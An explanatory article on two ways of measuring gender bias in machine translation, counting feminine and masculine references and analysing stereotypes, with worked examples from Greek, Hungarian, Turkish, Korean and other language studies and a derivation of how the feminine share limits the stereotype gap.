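# Frequency counts and stereotype analysis as measures of gender bias in translation

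## What are the two measures, and what harms are they meant to detect?

Machine translation systems often have to decide whether a person is a woman or a man when the original text doesn't specify. Gender bias is a systematic skew in those decisions. Some researchers measure it with frequency counts, which show how many people a system translates as feminine and how many as masculine. Others use stereotype analysis, which shows which people, jobs and traits it translates as feminine.

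*Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) includes an English sentence about a doctor, a nurse, a CEO, a secretary, a plumber and a cleaner who walk into a bar, along with Google Translate's Greek translation. The English doesn't indicate anyone's gender, but the Greek gives each person a masculine (*énas*) or feminine (*mia*) article. The Greek nouns for doctor and secretary can refer to women or men, so only the article shows the gender of those two people. Google Translate made the doctor, the CEO and the plumber masculine, and the nurse, the secretary and the cleaner feminine. A frequency count gives three women and three men, which looks perfectly balanced, but stereotype analysis shows that every job was given the gender conventionally associated with it.

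### Why translation forces a choice

Languages differ in how much speakers must express about a person's gender. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, a survey by Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021), distinguishes three types. Genderless languages, such as Turkish, Hungarian and Basque, express gender in only a few words, like those for "sister" and "brother", and use the same pronoun for everybody. English is a notional gender language. Most of its nouns for people (teacher, engineer, friend) apply to anyone, but its pronouns distinguish "he" from "she". In grammatical gender languages, such as Spanish and Greek, every noun belongs to a gender class. The class of a noun that refers to a person normally matches that person's gender, and articles, adjectives and some verb forms must agree with it.

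The survey's example is a sentence calling someone a good friend. The Turkish version, *O iyi bir arkadaş*, doesn't indicate the friend's gender. The English version has to begin with "he" or "she", but the rest stays the same. In Spanish, four words change with the friend's gender, giving *Ella es una buena amiga* for a woman and *Él es un buen amigo* for a man.

The boundaries between the types are less sharp than the labels suggest. Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues (2019), in *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions*, sort languages into five groups and place Basque among the genderless languages "with a few traces" of grammatical gender. Basque also has separate words for a female schoolteacher (*andereño*) and a male one (*maisu*), as Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) note in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*. Hungarian speakers can specify that a doctor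 is a woman by adding the suffix *-nő*. Speakers of genderless languages can therefore state a person's gender when they want to, but they are not obliged to.

Problems arise when translating from a language that doesn't require speakers to mark gender into one that does. The Hungarian sentence *ő egy mérnök* says that someone is an engineer without giving their gender, but an English version usually begins with "he" or "she". In translation from English into Spanish or Greek, the choice of gender affects the noun and every word that agrees with it. Even speakers' remarks about themselves can require this choice. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), in *ConGA*, a set of guidelines for marking gender in translated text, give the example "I am happy", which in Italian ends in *contenta* if the speaker is a woman and *contento* if the speaker is a man.

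Human translators face the same difficulty. Daphne du Maurier never gives the gender of the cook in her novel *Rebecca*, but Savoldi and colleagues recount that translators into five grammatical gender languages made the cook a man or a woman. A machine translating from English into Italian faces this problem even in simple sentences. Translation systems can sometimes avoid the choice by using neutral wording, such as the singular "they" in English or the new endings some Spanish speakers use, as in *Elle es une buene amigue*. But neutral wording is not always available or good style, so a system that produces one translation usually has to choose a gender.

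### Ambiguous and determined input

How to judge the resulting form depends on whether the source text reveals the person's gender. If it doesn't, the input is gender-ambiguous, and a feminine and a masculine translation are both correct. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The professor helped the kid". In Spanish the professor may be *profesor* or *profesora* and the kid *niño* or *niña*, which makes four correct translations, not counting newer non-binary forms.

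Gender-determined input reveals a person's gender, so a translation can get it wrong. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", an example from *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019), "her" shows that the doctor is a woman, so translating "doctor" as masculine is a mistake. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) shows two such mistakes in ChatGPT's Italian. A housekeeper referred to as "he" became the feminine *la governante*, and a farmer referred to as "she" became the masculine *il contadino*. Both English sentences are anti-stereotypical, meaning that the stated gender goes against the stereotype for the job. The same Italian nouns would have been correct in the pro-stereotypical cases, a female housekeeper and a male farmer.

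The distinction applies to each person in a text, not to whole sentences. In Stanovsky's example, the doctor is a woman, but nothing in the sentence indicates the nurse's gender. Rescigno and colleagues therefore have annotators label each English word that refers to a person as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, and number the people to tell them apart. They also count most proper names as ambiguous, because naming customs vary and a name may not match the person's pronouns. They make an exception for well-known public figures whose gender an annotator can look up.

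Whether a sentence is ambiguous also depends on how much of the surrounding text the system receives. An earlier sentence may have established the professor's gender, but a system given only the later sentence can't use that information. Since most studies test isolated sentences, some of the sentences they call ambiguous would be clear in their original documents.

A single translation of an ambiguous input cannot show bias. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues give the example of the English phrase "the actor", which can become *l'acteur* or *l'actrice* in French, and hold that neither choice is biased or unbiased by itself. Manna and colleagues write that without a cue in the source there is "no notion of correctness", and that one can observe only a default preference. Bias becomes visible only when many translations are compared, though even two can hint at it. In their 2025 review,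 Savoldi and colleagues put two short Finnish sentences with the pronoun *hän*, which covers both "he" and "she", through DeepL and Google Translate, and got "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". Vanmassenhove writes in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) that none of the English translations she lists from Hungarian is linguistically wrong, but that together they amount to stereotyping.

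"Many translations" has to mean translations of different sentences. If a system always returns the same output for the same input and translates "engineer" as a man in one sentence, repeating that sentence a thousand times adds no information. Test sets therefore vary the job, the wording around it, or both. Which pattern to look for is a separate choice that depends on what one thinks is bad about the pattern.

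### Three harms

Savoldi and colleagues argued in 2021 that anyone who calls a translation system biased should also be able to name the harm and the people who suffer it. Many papers on gender bias in translation instead treat it as a purely technical fault, a departure from some expected value. Savoldi and colleagues take their main division of harms from a keynote that Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, gave at a machine learning conference in 2017.

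According to Gizmodo's report on the talk, *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, Crawford said an allocative harm occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", as when a bank's software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Representational harms occur when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines ...", even if nobody loses a resource. In a Microsoft Research podcast (2018), Crawford gave the example of an image search for "CEO" that returned rows of white men in suits and, quite often, a Barbie doll as the first woman. Those results don't deny any applicant a job, but they portray the people who run companies as mostly white men.

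*Lawyers are Dishonest?* (2021), a paper on bias in databases of everyday knowledge, divides Crawford's broad category of representational harm into stereotyping, recognition, denigration and under-representation. For translation, the 2021 survey covers two representational harms, under-representation and stereotyping, and one allocative harm, worse quality of service.

Under-representation is the harm of making a group less visible. A translation can do this by mentioning women too rarely, for instance when it renders most of the women in a text as men. It can also exclude non-binary people if the system has no gender-neutral forms. The survey includes a subtler case, in which the translation loses what is distinctive about how members of a group express themselves, so that a woman's own text no longer refers to her as she would. Counting feminine and masculine forms shows when women are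 mentioned too rarely, but it doesn't measure whether non-binary people are represented, and it misses most of what makes up a person's style.

When the source text leaves a person's gender ambiguous, the only possible complaint is that the proportion of women in the output is too low, since the translation hasn't omitted any particular woman. Judging this requires a reference distribution, a set of gender shares to compare with the output. The reference could be equal shares, workforce statistics or people's beliefs about a job.

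Stereotyping is the harm of spreading generalisations about a group, for example that nurses are women and engineers are men. Savoldi and colleagues mean negative generalisations, and their examples concern prestige and looks. A translation might make teachers feminine but lecturers masculine, or switch a lecturer to feminine when the text calls the lecturer pretty. The link between women and nursing is not insulting in itself, but Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues object to it because, they argue, such patterns make the existing division of jobs look natural and so affect hiring, career plans and pay.

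Some stereotyping doesn't change the grammatical gender. In an example from the 2025 review, the Italian *È un professore* becomes "He is a professor", while *È una professoressa* becomes "She is a teacher". The translation gives the woman a lower rank, but a count would record one man, one woman and no errors because both pronouns are right.

Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some users, who must then spend more time or money correcting its output. The survey's example is a woman who has her biography translated and must then replace masculine forms in it. Savoldi and colleagues class this harm as allocative because a public translation service is a resource, and she gets less from it than a man would. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) have since studied this burden with actual users.

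A translation can cause this harm without being wrong. Italian has *un'infermiera* for a female nurse and *un infermiere* for a male one, and either correctly translates the noun in "I am a nurse". But if the writer is a man and the system offers only the feminine form, he has to correct it, so the stereotype can take up men's time too. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) argues that when a system returns a single version of an ambiguous text, the default may reflect a stereotype and also fails every user who needed the other form.

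In practice, the harms also occur together. Suppose somebody searches the web for women scientists and finds automatically translated pages that give the women masculine job titles. This makes the women less visible, which is under-representation, and over the years it may confirm readers' belief that science is a job for men.

### From harms to numbers

One number cannot measure both representational harms, even though one masculine noun can contribute to both. In a footnote to their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues explain why, using an observation that Cho and colleagues made in 2019 while studying translation from Korean into English. More feminine references in the output do not necessarily mean less bias, since the feminine forms may reflect a stereotype, as they do for hairdressers. Savoldi and colleagues see in this a tension between two kinds of test. Frequency counts are suited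 to detecting under-representation, while stereotyping calls for what they term a "qualitative-oriented analysis".

Qualitative need not mean without numbers. Somebody first has to decide which occupations people regard as women's work and which as men's, and that is a judgement about a society that no tally of word endings can supply. After that the counting can resume, separately within each group of jobs. (The Italian professor who became a teacher would still slip through, since the loss there is in the noun's meaning.)

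The feminine share is the proportion of references to people that a system translates as feminine, over a whole test set or for one occupation. The stereotype gap is $f_W - f_M$, where $f_W$ is the feminine share in occupations seen as women's work and $f_M$ is the feminine share in those seen as men's work. The gap ranges from −100 to +100 percentage points, and it is zero whenever the system uses feminine forms at the same rate in both groups, however high or low that rate is.

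For the six people in the Greek bar, the feminine share is three out of six, or 50%. All three jobs conventionally associated with women came out feminine and none of the other three did, so the stereotype gap is 100 − 0 = 100 points, the largest possible value. A system with a complete masculine default, which uses a masculine form whenever the source gives no gender, would make all six people men. Its feminine share would be 0%, the worst possible result for the visibility of women, but its stereotype gap would be zero.

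## What does counting feminine and masculine references show?

A frequency count requires far more references than the six people in the Greek bar, so researchers generate hundreds or thousands. They write a template sentence in a language that leaves gender open, such as the Hungarian *ő egy ...* ("he or she is a ..."), and insert each job title from a long list. They translate every sentence with the system, use a script to search each English output for "he", "she" or a neutral pronoun, and divide each pronoun's count by the number of sentences.

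Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, counted feminine and masculine references in Google Translate's output. They took job titles from a US Bureau of Labor Statistics table of the 2017 American workforce, *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. They split lines that covered several jobs and removed titles that were too vague or that already specify a gender, such as "waiter/waitress", which left 1,019 titles in 22 categories. They put each title into sentences in twelve languages, including Finnish, Turkish, Yoruba and Japanese, which produced more than 12,000 English translations.

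Google Translate used a feminine pronoun in 11.8% of the translations, a masculine one in 58.9% and a neutral one in 15.9%. In the remaining 13.4%, the script could not identify a pronoun. The feminine share was 4.2% for jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics and 23.3% for jobs in healthcare, where "he" was still about twice as common as "she".

Women made up an average of 35.9% of workers across the same job titles. Prates and colleagues concluded that the workforce's gender balance could not explain such a strong masculine default, though whether the workforce is the right standard of comparison is a separate question. Their tests date from 2018, and in December of that year Google began showing both a feminine and a masculine translation for some inputs.

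### What belongs in the denominator

The 11.8% figure is a share of all translations, including those with a neutral pronoun or none, so it measures how often a reader comes across "she". Among translations with "he" or "she", the feminine share is 11.76 / (11.76 + 58.93), or 16.6%. This measures how often the system uses "she" when it assigns a person one of the two genders.

The choice can even change the ranking of results. The table has figures from Prates and colleagues for six of the twelve source languages. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

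| Source language | "She" (%) | "He" (%) | Neutral (%) | Unclassified (%) | "She" among gendered pronouns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 34.4 | 56.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 | 37.8 |
| Estonian | 17.4 | 72.2 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 19.4 |
| Bengali | 16.8 | 37.8 | 25.6 | 19.8 | 30.7 |
| Malay | 3.8 | 88.4 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 4.1 |
| Basque | 0.4 | 5.5 | 58.6 | 35.5 | 6.7 |
| Japanese | 0.0 | 66.9 | 24.4 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
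| All twelve | 11.8 | 58.9 | 15.9 | 13.4 | 16.6 |

Estonian and Bengali have almost the same feminine share of all translations, but Bengali's share of gendered pronouns is 11 points higher. Malay has a higher feminine share than Basque among all translations but a lower one among gendered pronouns. Only 60 of the 1,019 Basque sentences were translated with "he" or "she", and only four of those with "she". The Basque template, *... bat da*, contains no pronoun for Google Translate to translate. A low feminine share can therefore mean that nearly all the translations used "he", as with Malay, or that few used a gendered pronoun at all, as with Basque.

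Murillo and colleagues avoided the problem of the missing pronoun by translating Basque into Spanish and French and checking nouns and articles instead. They used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to extract the job and its article from each translation. In 100 sentences they checked by hand, it extracted the jobs with 95.5% accuracy. Even a correct extraction can distort the count. The translation model MADLAD-400 often turned *ertzain*, a Basque police officer, into *la Ertzaintza*, the name of the police force. The feminine article is then counted as a reference to a woman, although the translation no longer mentions a person.

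Researchers also have to decide how to count "he/she". In *She Elicits Requirements and He Tests*, Treude and Hata (2023) took 56 English sentences about software engineering tasks, all with "she" as the subject. They used DeepL, a translation service, to put each one into Finnish and back 100 times, in varying order, to see which pronoun returned. In *Investigating Markers and Drivers of Gender Bias in Machine Translations*, Barclay and Sami repeated the test twice. "She" came back in 240 of 5,600 translations in the original data of March 2023, in 244 in June and in only 3 in October. "He or she" had never appeared before October, when it turned up 234 times.

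Whether women became less visible between March and October depends on the counting rule. The share of "she" alone fell from 4.3% to 0.05%. But Treude and Hata had counted "he/she" and "he or she" as feminine and not as masculine, and by that rule the feminine share hardly changed, from 19.3% to 18.8%. Barclay and Sami say the change arguably reduced bias, since "he or she" covers both genders. They also object to treating every "he" as a man. English has a long tradition of using "he" for a person of unknown gender, and these systems' training texts must contain many examples of it.

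### What the average is an average of

Prates and colleagues gave every job title the same weight, but job lists divide some fields much more finely than others. Production, which covers factory and workshop jobs, has 264 of the 1,019 titles, or 26%, but employed 5.5% of American workers in 2017, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Education has 2% of the titles and 6% of the workers.

The weighting of jobs makes little difference to the overall feminine share. Google Translate used "she" for 14.3% of the many production titles, compared with 11.8% of all titles. Without the production titles, the overall share would drop to 10.9%. Averaging over the 22 categories instead of the titles raises it to 12.5%.

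The averaging method changes the workforce figure much more than the translation figure. Women's participation is 35.9% averaged over job titles and about 44% averaged over the 22 categories. It is 46.9% if every worker counts once, as in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' own total. So the gap between the translation and workforce figures is 24 percentage points averaged over titles and 32 averaged over categories. The averages over titles are also partly estimated. The bureau publishes no gender figures for jobs with fewer than 50,000 workers, so Prates and colleagues assigned those jobs the percentage for their whole category.

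The average depends more on the languages than on the jobs. The twelve languages also have equal weight in it, and their feminine shares range from zero for Japanese to 34.4% for Finnish. (A figure caption in the same paper gives 0.2% for Japanese, which would be two job titles.) Without Finnish and Hungarian, which had almost identical shares, the average would fall from 11.8% to 7.2%. The results depended so heavily on the source language that no single number describes how Google Translate treated gender-neutral sentences in 2018.

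Google Translate may not have chosen the pronoun in some of the Hungarian "she" translations. In slides from October 2019, Avelar and Lamb acknowledge that none of the paper's authors spoke the source languages. They had machine-translated the English job titles into those languages before translating them back. The paper's Hungarian example for "nurse" is *ápolónő*, which has the feminine suffix *-nő*, so "She's a nurse" is the correct translation. The Hungarian word already specifies a woman, but the paper counts the translation as if Google Translate had chosen the pronoun.

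### How much the wording matters

Another limitation listed in the same slides is that the study used only one template per word in every language except Bengali. Ciora, Iren and Alikhani (2021), in *Examining Covert Gender Bias*, tested how much a small change to the template can affect the results. In April 2021 they translated 1,617 job titles from Turkish into English with four commercial systems, using the sentence *O bir ...* ("he or she is a ..."). The feminine share was 1.1% for Google Translate, 1.2% for Amazon Translate, 3.8% for Microsoft Translator and 5.1% for SYSTRAN.

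They then put an adjective in front of the job. With "very good", 13% of the feminine pronouns became masculine, and with "very bad", 38% did. Fewer than 0.5% of the masculine pronouns became feminine. For example, the pronoun for an intensive care nurse changed from "she" to "he" when the nurse was described as very bad. A researcher who had used the "very bad" template would have reported a feminine share about a third lower for the same systems and jobs.

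These shares also rest on small numbers. Google Translate's 1.1% is 18 job titles and Amazon's 1.2% is 19, so their ranking depends on a single title. The results also don't show that Google Translate became more masculine after 2018, when Prates and colleagues measured 2.7% for Turkish, because the two job lists are different. A list with more subdivisions of nursing would have produced a higher share.

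Small numbers are a bigger problem in the adjective test that Prates and colleagues added to their study. They replaced the job with one of 21 adjectives, as in "he or she is shy", and concluded that "shy" and "desirable" attract more feminine pronouns, while "guilty" and "cruel" are almost always masculine. Their percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, so each adjective has only eleven translations. "Shy" became "she" in four, "he" in three and neutral in three, with one unclassified. If one of the feminine translations had been masculine, "shy" would have had more masculine pronouns than feminine ones. For "desirable", the figures contradict the conclusion, with one "she", four "he" and five neutral pronouns. The total across all the adjectives is more reliable, with "she" in 34 of 231 translations and "he" in 114.

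Ciora and colleagues ran a larger version with 97 Turkish adjectives, which they classified using an earlier survey in which Turkish students described men and women. Only 6.7% of the translations had a feminine pronoun, and 83% of those contained an adjective that the students associated with women. When the researchers reworded sentences such as "he or she is weak" as "he or she is someone who is weak", about three quarters of the feminine pronouns became masculine, even though the added words refer to a person without indicating gender.

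### When the man needs no label

Pronoun counts work only when the target language has gendered pronouns. Turkish has none, so Ciora and colleagues looked at optional markers of gender in translations into Turkish. Turkish has no common single word for "sister" or "brother", so a speaker can say *kardeş* ("sibling") or add a word to specify a female sibling (*kız kardeş*) or a male one (*erkek kardeş*). Google Translate specified that the sibling was female when it translated "My sister is a soccer player", but it used only the word for "sibling" in the matching sentence about a brother.

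The researchers wrote 120 English sentences about women and 120 about men, combining four kinds of subject with stereotypically masculine or feminine jobs, descriptions and activities. English marks the gender of these subjects, but Turkish can leave it out. In their Turkish translations, the four systems left out the gender of 47.7% of the men and 25% of the women. The unmarked women were all translated as *yeğen* ("niece" or "nephew"), which the systems never marked for either gender. For the other three kinds of subject, they marked every woman as a woman and left roughly 30% of the men unmarked.

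In a frequency count of these Turkish translations, women would make up about 59% of the people whose gender is explicit, although the English sentences were evenly divided. This happens because the systems more often left a man's gender unmarked, but it could be mistaken for a skew in favour of women's visibility. Ciora and colleagues cite the linguist Friederike Braun, who found that Turkish speakers tend to understand neutral words for people as referring to men. The same masculine default that lowers the feminine share of English pronouns raises the feminine share of explicit references in Turkish.

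The systems also omitted a man's gender more often when the description was stereotypically masculine (52.1% of sentences) than when it was stereotypically feminine (about 43%). For example, they translated young men who played soccer into Turkish as young people, but specified that young men who worked as secretaries were male.

### What a total can and cannot establish

The direction of the skew in English pronouns, at least, doesn't depend on any of these choices. Newer counts, including counts of gendered nouns, show the same direction. *Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) used sentences from six genderless languages that mention a man and a woman, then use a pronoun that could refer to either, such as "Sally and Adam are rivals. *O* runs faster." Where stereotypes might influence the choice, Google Translate wrote "he" in 75.3% of cases and "she" in 19.5%. GPT-4 wrote "he"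 in 60.2%, "she" in 22.3% and "they" in 13.0%. In a study by Murillo and colleagues (2026), every system, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, favoured masculine forms for Basque job titles.

The size of the skew is much harder to compare across studies. Google Translate's feminine share was 29.1% in sentences that Zahraei and Emami classified as neutral and 19.5% in those they classified as open to stereotypes. A ten-point difference between two systems would therefore mean little if researchers had tested them on different sentences. Manna and colleagues gave three language models the same sentences without gender cues, so the models' results are comparable. Llama 2 and TowerBase produced about 85% masculine forms. TowerInstruct, a version of TowerBase trained to follow instructions, produced feminine forms more often, in about 25% of cases.

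Counts can also measure changes over time, on the same condition. The Finnish tests from March and June 2023 differ by only four occurrences of "she" out of 5,600, so the fall to three in October is very unlikely to be chance. Barclay and Sami infer that DeepL had changed its system, probably by adding a rule that favours "he or she". The counts show that the change happened between June and October, but understanding it also required looking at the other pronouns.

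A total doesn't show which people a system translated as women. Ciora and colleagues list the 17 job titles that at least three of their four systems made feminine. Six are kinds of nurse, and five concern hair, skin or make-up. The others include a fashion designer, a housekeeping aide and a fitter of bridal gowns. If the 18 job titles that Google Translate made feminine had all been kinds of engineer, its feminine share would still have been 1.1%.

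Across the 22 job categories in Prates and colleagues' tables, the correlation between women's participation and the share of feminine pronouns is about 0.75. Prates and colleagues report no correlation, apparently because the histograms of the two measures had different shapes. Healthcare support, where women held 87% of the jobs, had the highest feminine share (25%), and architecture and engineering, where they held 16%, had the lowest (2.3%). The overall feminine share of 11.8% doesn't capture this pattern, because it would have been the same if Google Translate had distributed the same number of feminine pronouns across the jobs at random.

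## Why can a higher feminine count go with more stereotyping?

A system that rarely writes "she" cannot use it much more often for some jobs than for others. If its developers weaken the masculine default, "she" becomes more common, but perhaps only for nurses and hairdressers, which would widen the stereotype gap. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019) examined this problem in three commercial Korean-to-English translation systems in *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*.

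Korean has words for "she" (*kunye*) and "he" (*ku*), but it also has expressions that don't give a gender, and Cho and colleagues used two of them. *Kyay* is informal and refers to someone of the speaker's age or younger, while *ku salam* ("the person") is more formal. They combined each with 735 job titles from a government employment website and 324 words or phrases of praise or criticism, such as "kind". They left out job titles that reveal a gender, such as *haynye*, a woman diver, and descriptions of people's looks, wealth or education. They wrote each sentence with and without a polite ending, for a total of 4,236. They tested Google Translate and two Korean services, Naver's Papago and Kakao's translator.

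### A single score for each system

Cho and colleagues wanted one number for comparing systems. For a set of sentences, let $p_w$, $p_m$ and $p_n$ be the shares of translations that are feminine, masculine and neutral. Their index is

$$P = \sqrt{p_w\,p_m + p_n}.$$

Higher scores are meant to be better. Without neutral translations, the index is 0 if all translations have the same gender and reaches its maximum of 0.5 if half are feminine. It reaches 1 only if every translation is neutral.

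Because $p_w p_m$ is at most $(1-p_n)^2/4$, the index is at most $(1+p_n)/2$, so any score above 0.5 requires some neutral translations. *Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted* (Singh, 2023) applied the index to Hindi-to-English translation, and the best system averaged 0.742. That system must have used neutral wording in at least 48% of its translations, averaged over the sets of test sentences. Because neutral wording raises the score, a system that never writes "she" can match one that uses "he" and "she" equally. For example, a system that writes "he" in 75% of sentences and neutral wording in the other 25% scores $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$, the same as an even split between "he" and "she".

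In the Korean test, neutral translations made up at most 0.4% of each set, so the index depended almost entirely on the feminine share. The table gives the index for five of the seven overlapping sets, with the feminine share in brackets. The other two sets contain the polite and the impolite sentences.

| Sentence set | Sentences | Google | Papago | Kakao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 2,940 | 0.255 (6.9%) | 0.221 (5.0%) | 0.124 (1.5%) |
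| Positive descriptions | 496 | 0.428 (23.6%) | 0.269 (7.9%) | 0.126 (1.6%) |
| Negative descriptions | 800 | 0.348 (13.6%) | 0.187 (3.5%) | 0.131 (1.8%) |
| Informal pronoun | 2,118 | 0.402 (20.3%) | 0.394 (19.2%) | 0.175 (3.2%) |
| Formal pronoun | 2,118 | 0.057 (0.0%) | 0.049 (0.1%) | 0.022 (0.0%) |
| Average of all seven sets | | 0.299 | 0.250 | 0.118 |

Google has the highest score and Kakao the lowest, both on average and for occupations, but Papago's figures are inconsistent. The informal and formal sets together contain all 4,236 sentences, as do the occupation, positive and negative sets, so both groupings should give the same number of feminine translations. They do for Google (429) and Kakao (67). For Papago, the first grouping gives 409 and the second 213, while the polite and impolite sets give 490. Perhaps Papago's output changed between runs. If 409 is the right total and the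 figures for descriptions are correct, Papago's feminine share for occupations would be 11.6%, well above Google's. We can therefore be sure only that Kakao ranks last.

### Bias from volume and bias from prejudice

Cho and colleagues distinguish two influences on these scores. Volume bias comes from how often each gender appears in the text a system learned from. If men appear more often, the system tends to write "he" whatever the sentence is about, which lowers the feminine share everywhere. Social bias comes from prejudices about particular words, such as the assumption that hairdressers are women, and it can raise the feminine share for some jobs. A high feminine share may therefore mean that volume bias is weak or that social bias is strong.

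Cho and colleagues read the translations and found that Google's followed familiar stereotypes, with engineers, technicians and professors mostly masculine, and fashion designers and hairdressers feminine. They concluded that social bias had partly offset Google's volume bias, which would mean that its top score for occupations was partly due to stereotyping. Kakao made everyone masculine except a few people in jobs related to design or nursing.

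Unlike the other systems, Papago often made researchers and engineers feminine and people in cooking jobs masculine. Cho and colleagues suspected that Naver had modified the system to reduce gender bias, and thought the change had reduced both kinds. They therefore cautioned against concluding from the scores that Papago was more biased than Google about occupations. As evidence, they describe the output but don't give the feminine share for each type of job, so the three stereotype gaps can't be calculated.

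The two Korean pronouns are a clearer example. Google used "she" in 429 of the 2,118 informal sentences and in none of the formal ones, although the jobs and descriptions were the same. Cho and colleagues suggest that formal writing, such as news articles and technical reports, refers to men more often, which would make this a difference in volume bias. Because Google never used "she" for the formal pronoun, whether the person was a hairdresser or an engineer, its stereotype gap there had to be zero. A gap became possible with the informal pronoun, which Google translated as "she" in 13.8% of the occupation sentences.

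### How the feminine share limits the stereotype gap

Suppose that a test contains equal numbers of jobs seen as women's work and as men's work, and that each job appears equally often. With feminine shares of $a$ in the women's jobs and $b$ in the men's jobs, the overall feminine share $F$ and the stereotype gap $S$ are

$$F = \frac{a+b}{2}, \qquad S = a-b.$$

Rearranging gives $a = F + S/2$ and $b = F - S/2$. Since $b$ can't be negative, $S$ can't exceed $2F$. Since $a$ can't exceed 1, $S$ can't exceed $2(1-F)$. Together,

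$$S \le 2\min(F,\,1-F).$$

A system that translates 5% of people as women can therefore have a gap of at most 10 percentage points, which occurs when it translates 10% of people in women's jobs as women and nobody in men's jobs. The limit rises to 60 points when the system translates 30% of people as women, and to 100 points at 50%.

In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) replaced "he" and "she" with "they" in English test sentences about people's jobs. Gemma 2, a general language model, used feminine forms in 13.9% of its German translations where a gender was detectable. GemmaX2, a version trained further for translation, used them in 30.9%. If the two groups of jobs are equally common, the extra training raised the largest possible gap between them from about 28 percentage points to 62. The actual gap depends on which jobs GemmaX2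 makes feminine.

When women make up more than 50% of people, the limit on the gap falls again. If 80% of people are women, the gap can't exceed 40 points, because at least 60% of the people in men's jobs must be women. Some language models reach such shares when they write stories instead of translating. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found that women usually made up between 65% and more than 80% of the characters in stories by ten models. Of 106 occupations, 35 had female characters in at least 80% of the stories, and only five had male characters that often.

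The limit changes if the two groups of jobs differ in size. If women's jobs make up a fraction $w$ of the list, the gap can be as large as $F/w$, as long as $F$ is no greater than $w$. For example, if women's jobs are a fifth of the list, a feminine share of 5% allows a gap of 25 points, compared with 10 when the groups are equal. A low feminine share is therefore weaker evidence of a small gap when the list contains few women's jobs.

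### Four systems with the same jobs

The next table compares four hypothetical systems on a test with equal groups of jobs and no neutral translations. It gives the index for the whole test and for each group.

| System | Feminine share, women's jobs | Feminine share, men's jobs | Overall feminine share | Stereotype gap (points) | Index, all jobs | Index, women's jobs | Index, men's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
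| Almost all masculine | 2% | 0% | 1% | 2 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Feminine mainly in women's jobs | 60% | 2% | 31% | 58 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sorted by stereotype | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the almost entirely masculine system with the one that uses feminine forms mainly in women's jobs would raise the feminine share from 1% to 31% and the index from 0.10 to 0.46. But it would also widen the stereotype gap from 2 to 58 points, so the old system would rank better on that measure.

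The coin toss and the system that sorts by stereotype both make half of all people women and score 0.50 on the index, yet their gaps are 0 and 100 points. Cho and colleagues recommend neutral or random translations for sentences like theirs, and the coin toss is random. But their index, calculated over all jobs, gives it the same score as a system that makes every nurse a woman and every engineer a man.

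Calculating the index separately for each group solves this problem. The coin toss scores 0.50 in both groups, and the sorting system scores 0 in both because it gives everyone in a group the same gender. In an appendix, Cho and colleagues make the related point that a system that always translates a given sentence the same way may look balanced or lopsided depending on how researchers divide the sentences. This is one reason for using several sets. But all 735 jobs are in a single set, where feminine hairdressers can offset masculine engineers.

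Even the separate scores don't measure stereotyping, because the index measures how mixed the genders are within a group, not which gender dominates. A system that makes everyone masculine scores 0 in both groups, the same as the system that sorts by stereotype, even though the all-masculine system has a stereotype gap of zero. The feminine share in each group shows which gender dominates.

A small stereotype gap can mislead too. The almost entirely masculine system has a gap of only 2 points, but every woman in its output has a stereotypically feminine job. In the output of the system with a gap of 58 points, 60 of the 62 women do, or 97%. The first system's gap is small because women are rare in its output, not because it assigns them jobs more fairly. Kakao's output, with its few women in design and nursing, resembles this case. Singh saw a similar effect in Hindi sentences that state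 a person's gender, where systems with a strong masculine default did about equally well on pro-stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

### Why the two biases can change separately

The training text is a clear source of volume bias. Women speak only 30% of the sentences in Europarl, a collection of European Parliament debates that developers use to train translation systems, according to a 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues. In *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization* (2023), Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues counted German job titles in a sample of about a million sentences from a widely used training collection. They found 1,351 feminine forms, nearly ten times as many masculine ones, and only seven with the gender-inclusive ending *\*in*, as in *Mechaniker\*in*.

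The way a system chooses among possible translations can exaggerate such imbalances. Many systems use beam search, which looks for a highly probable sentence. Savoldi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Roberts and colleagues showing that beam search favours the more frequent masculine pronouns, unlike choosing at random according to the model's probabilities.

A made-up example shows how the feminine share can be linked to the stereotype gap. Suppose a system translates equal numbers of women's and men's jobs. It gives "she" a probability of between 20% and 60% for women's jobs and between 0% and 40% for men's jobs, spread evenly over each range. If it always writes the more probable pronoun, it uses "she" for a quarter of the women's jobs and none of the men's jobs. The feminine share is then 12.5% and the stereotype gap is 25 points.

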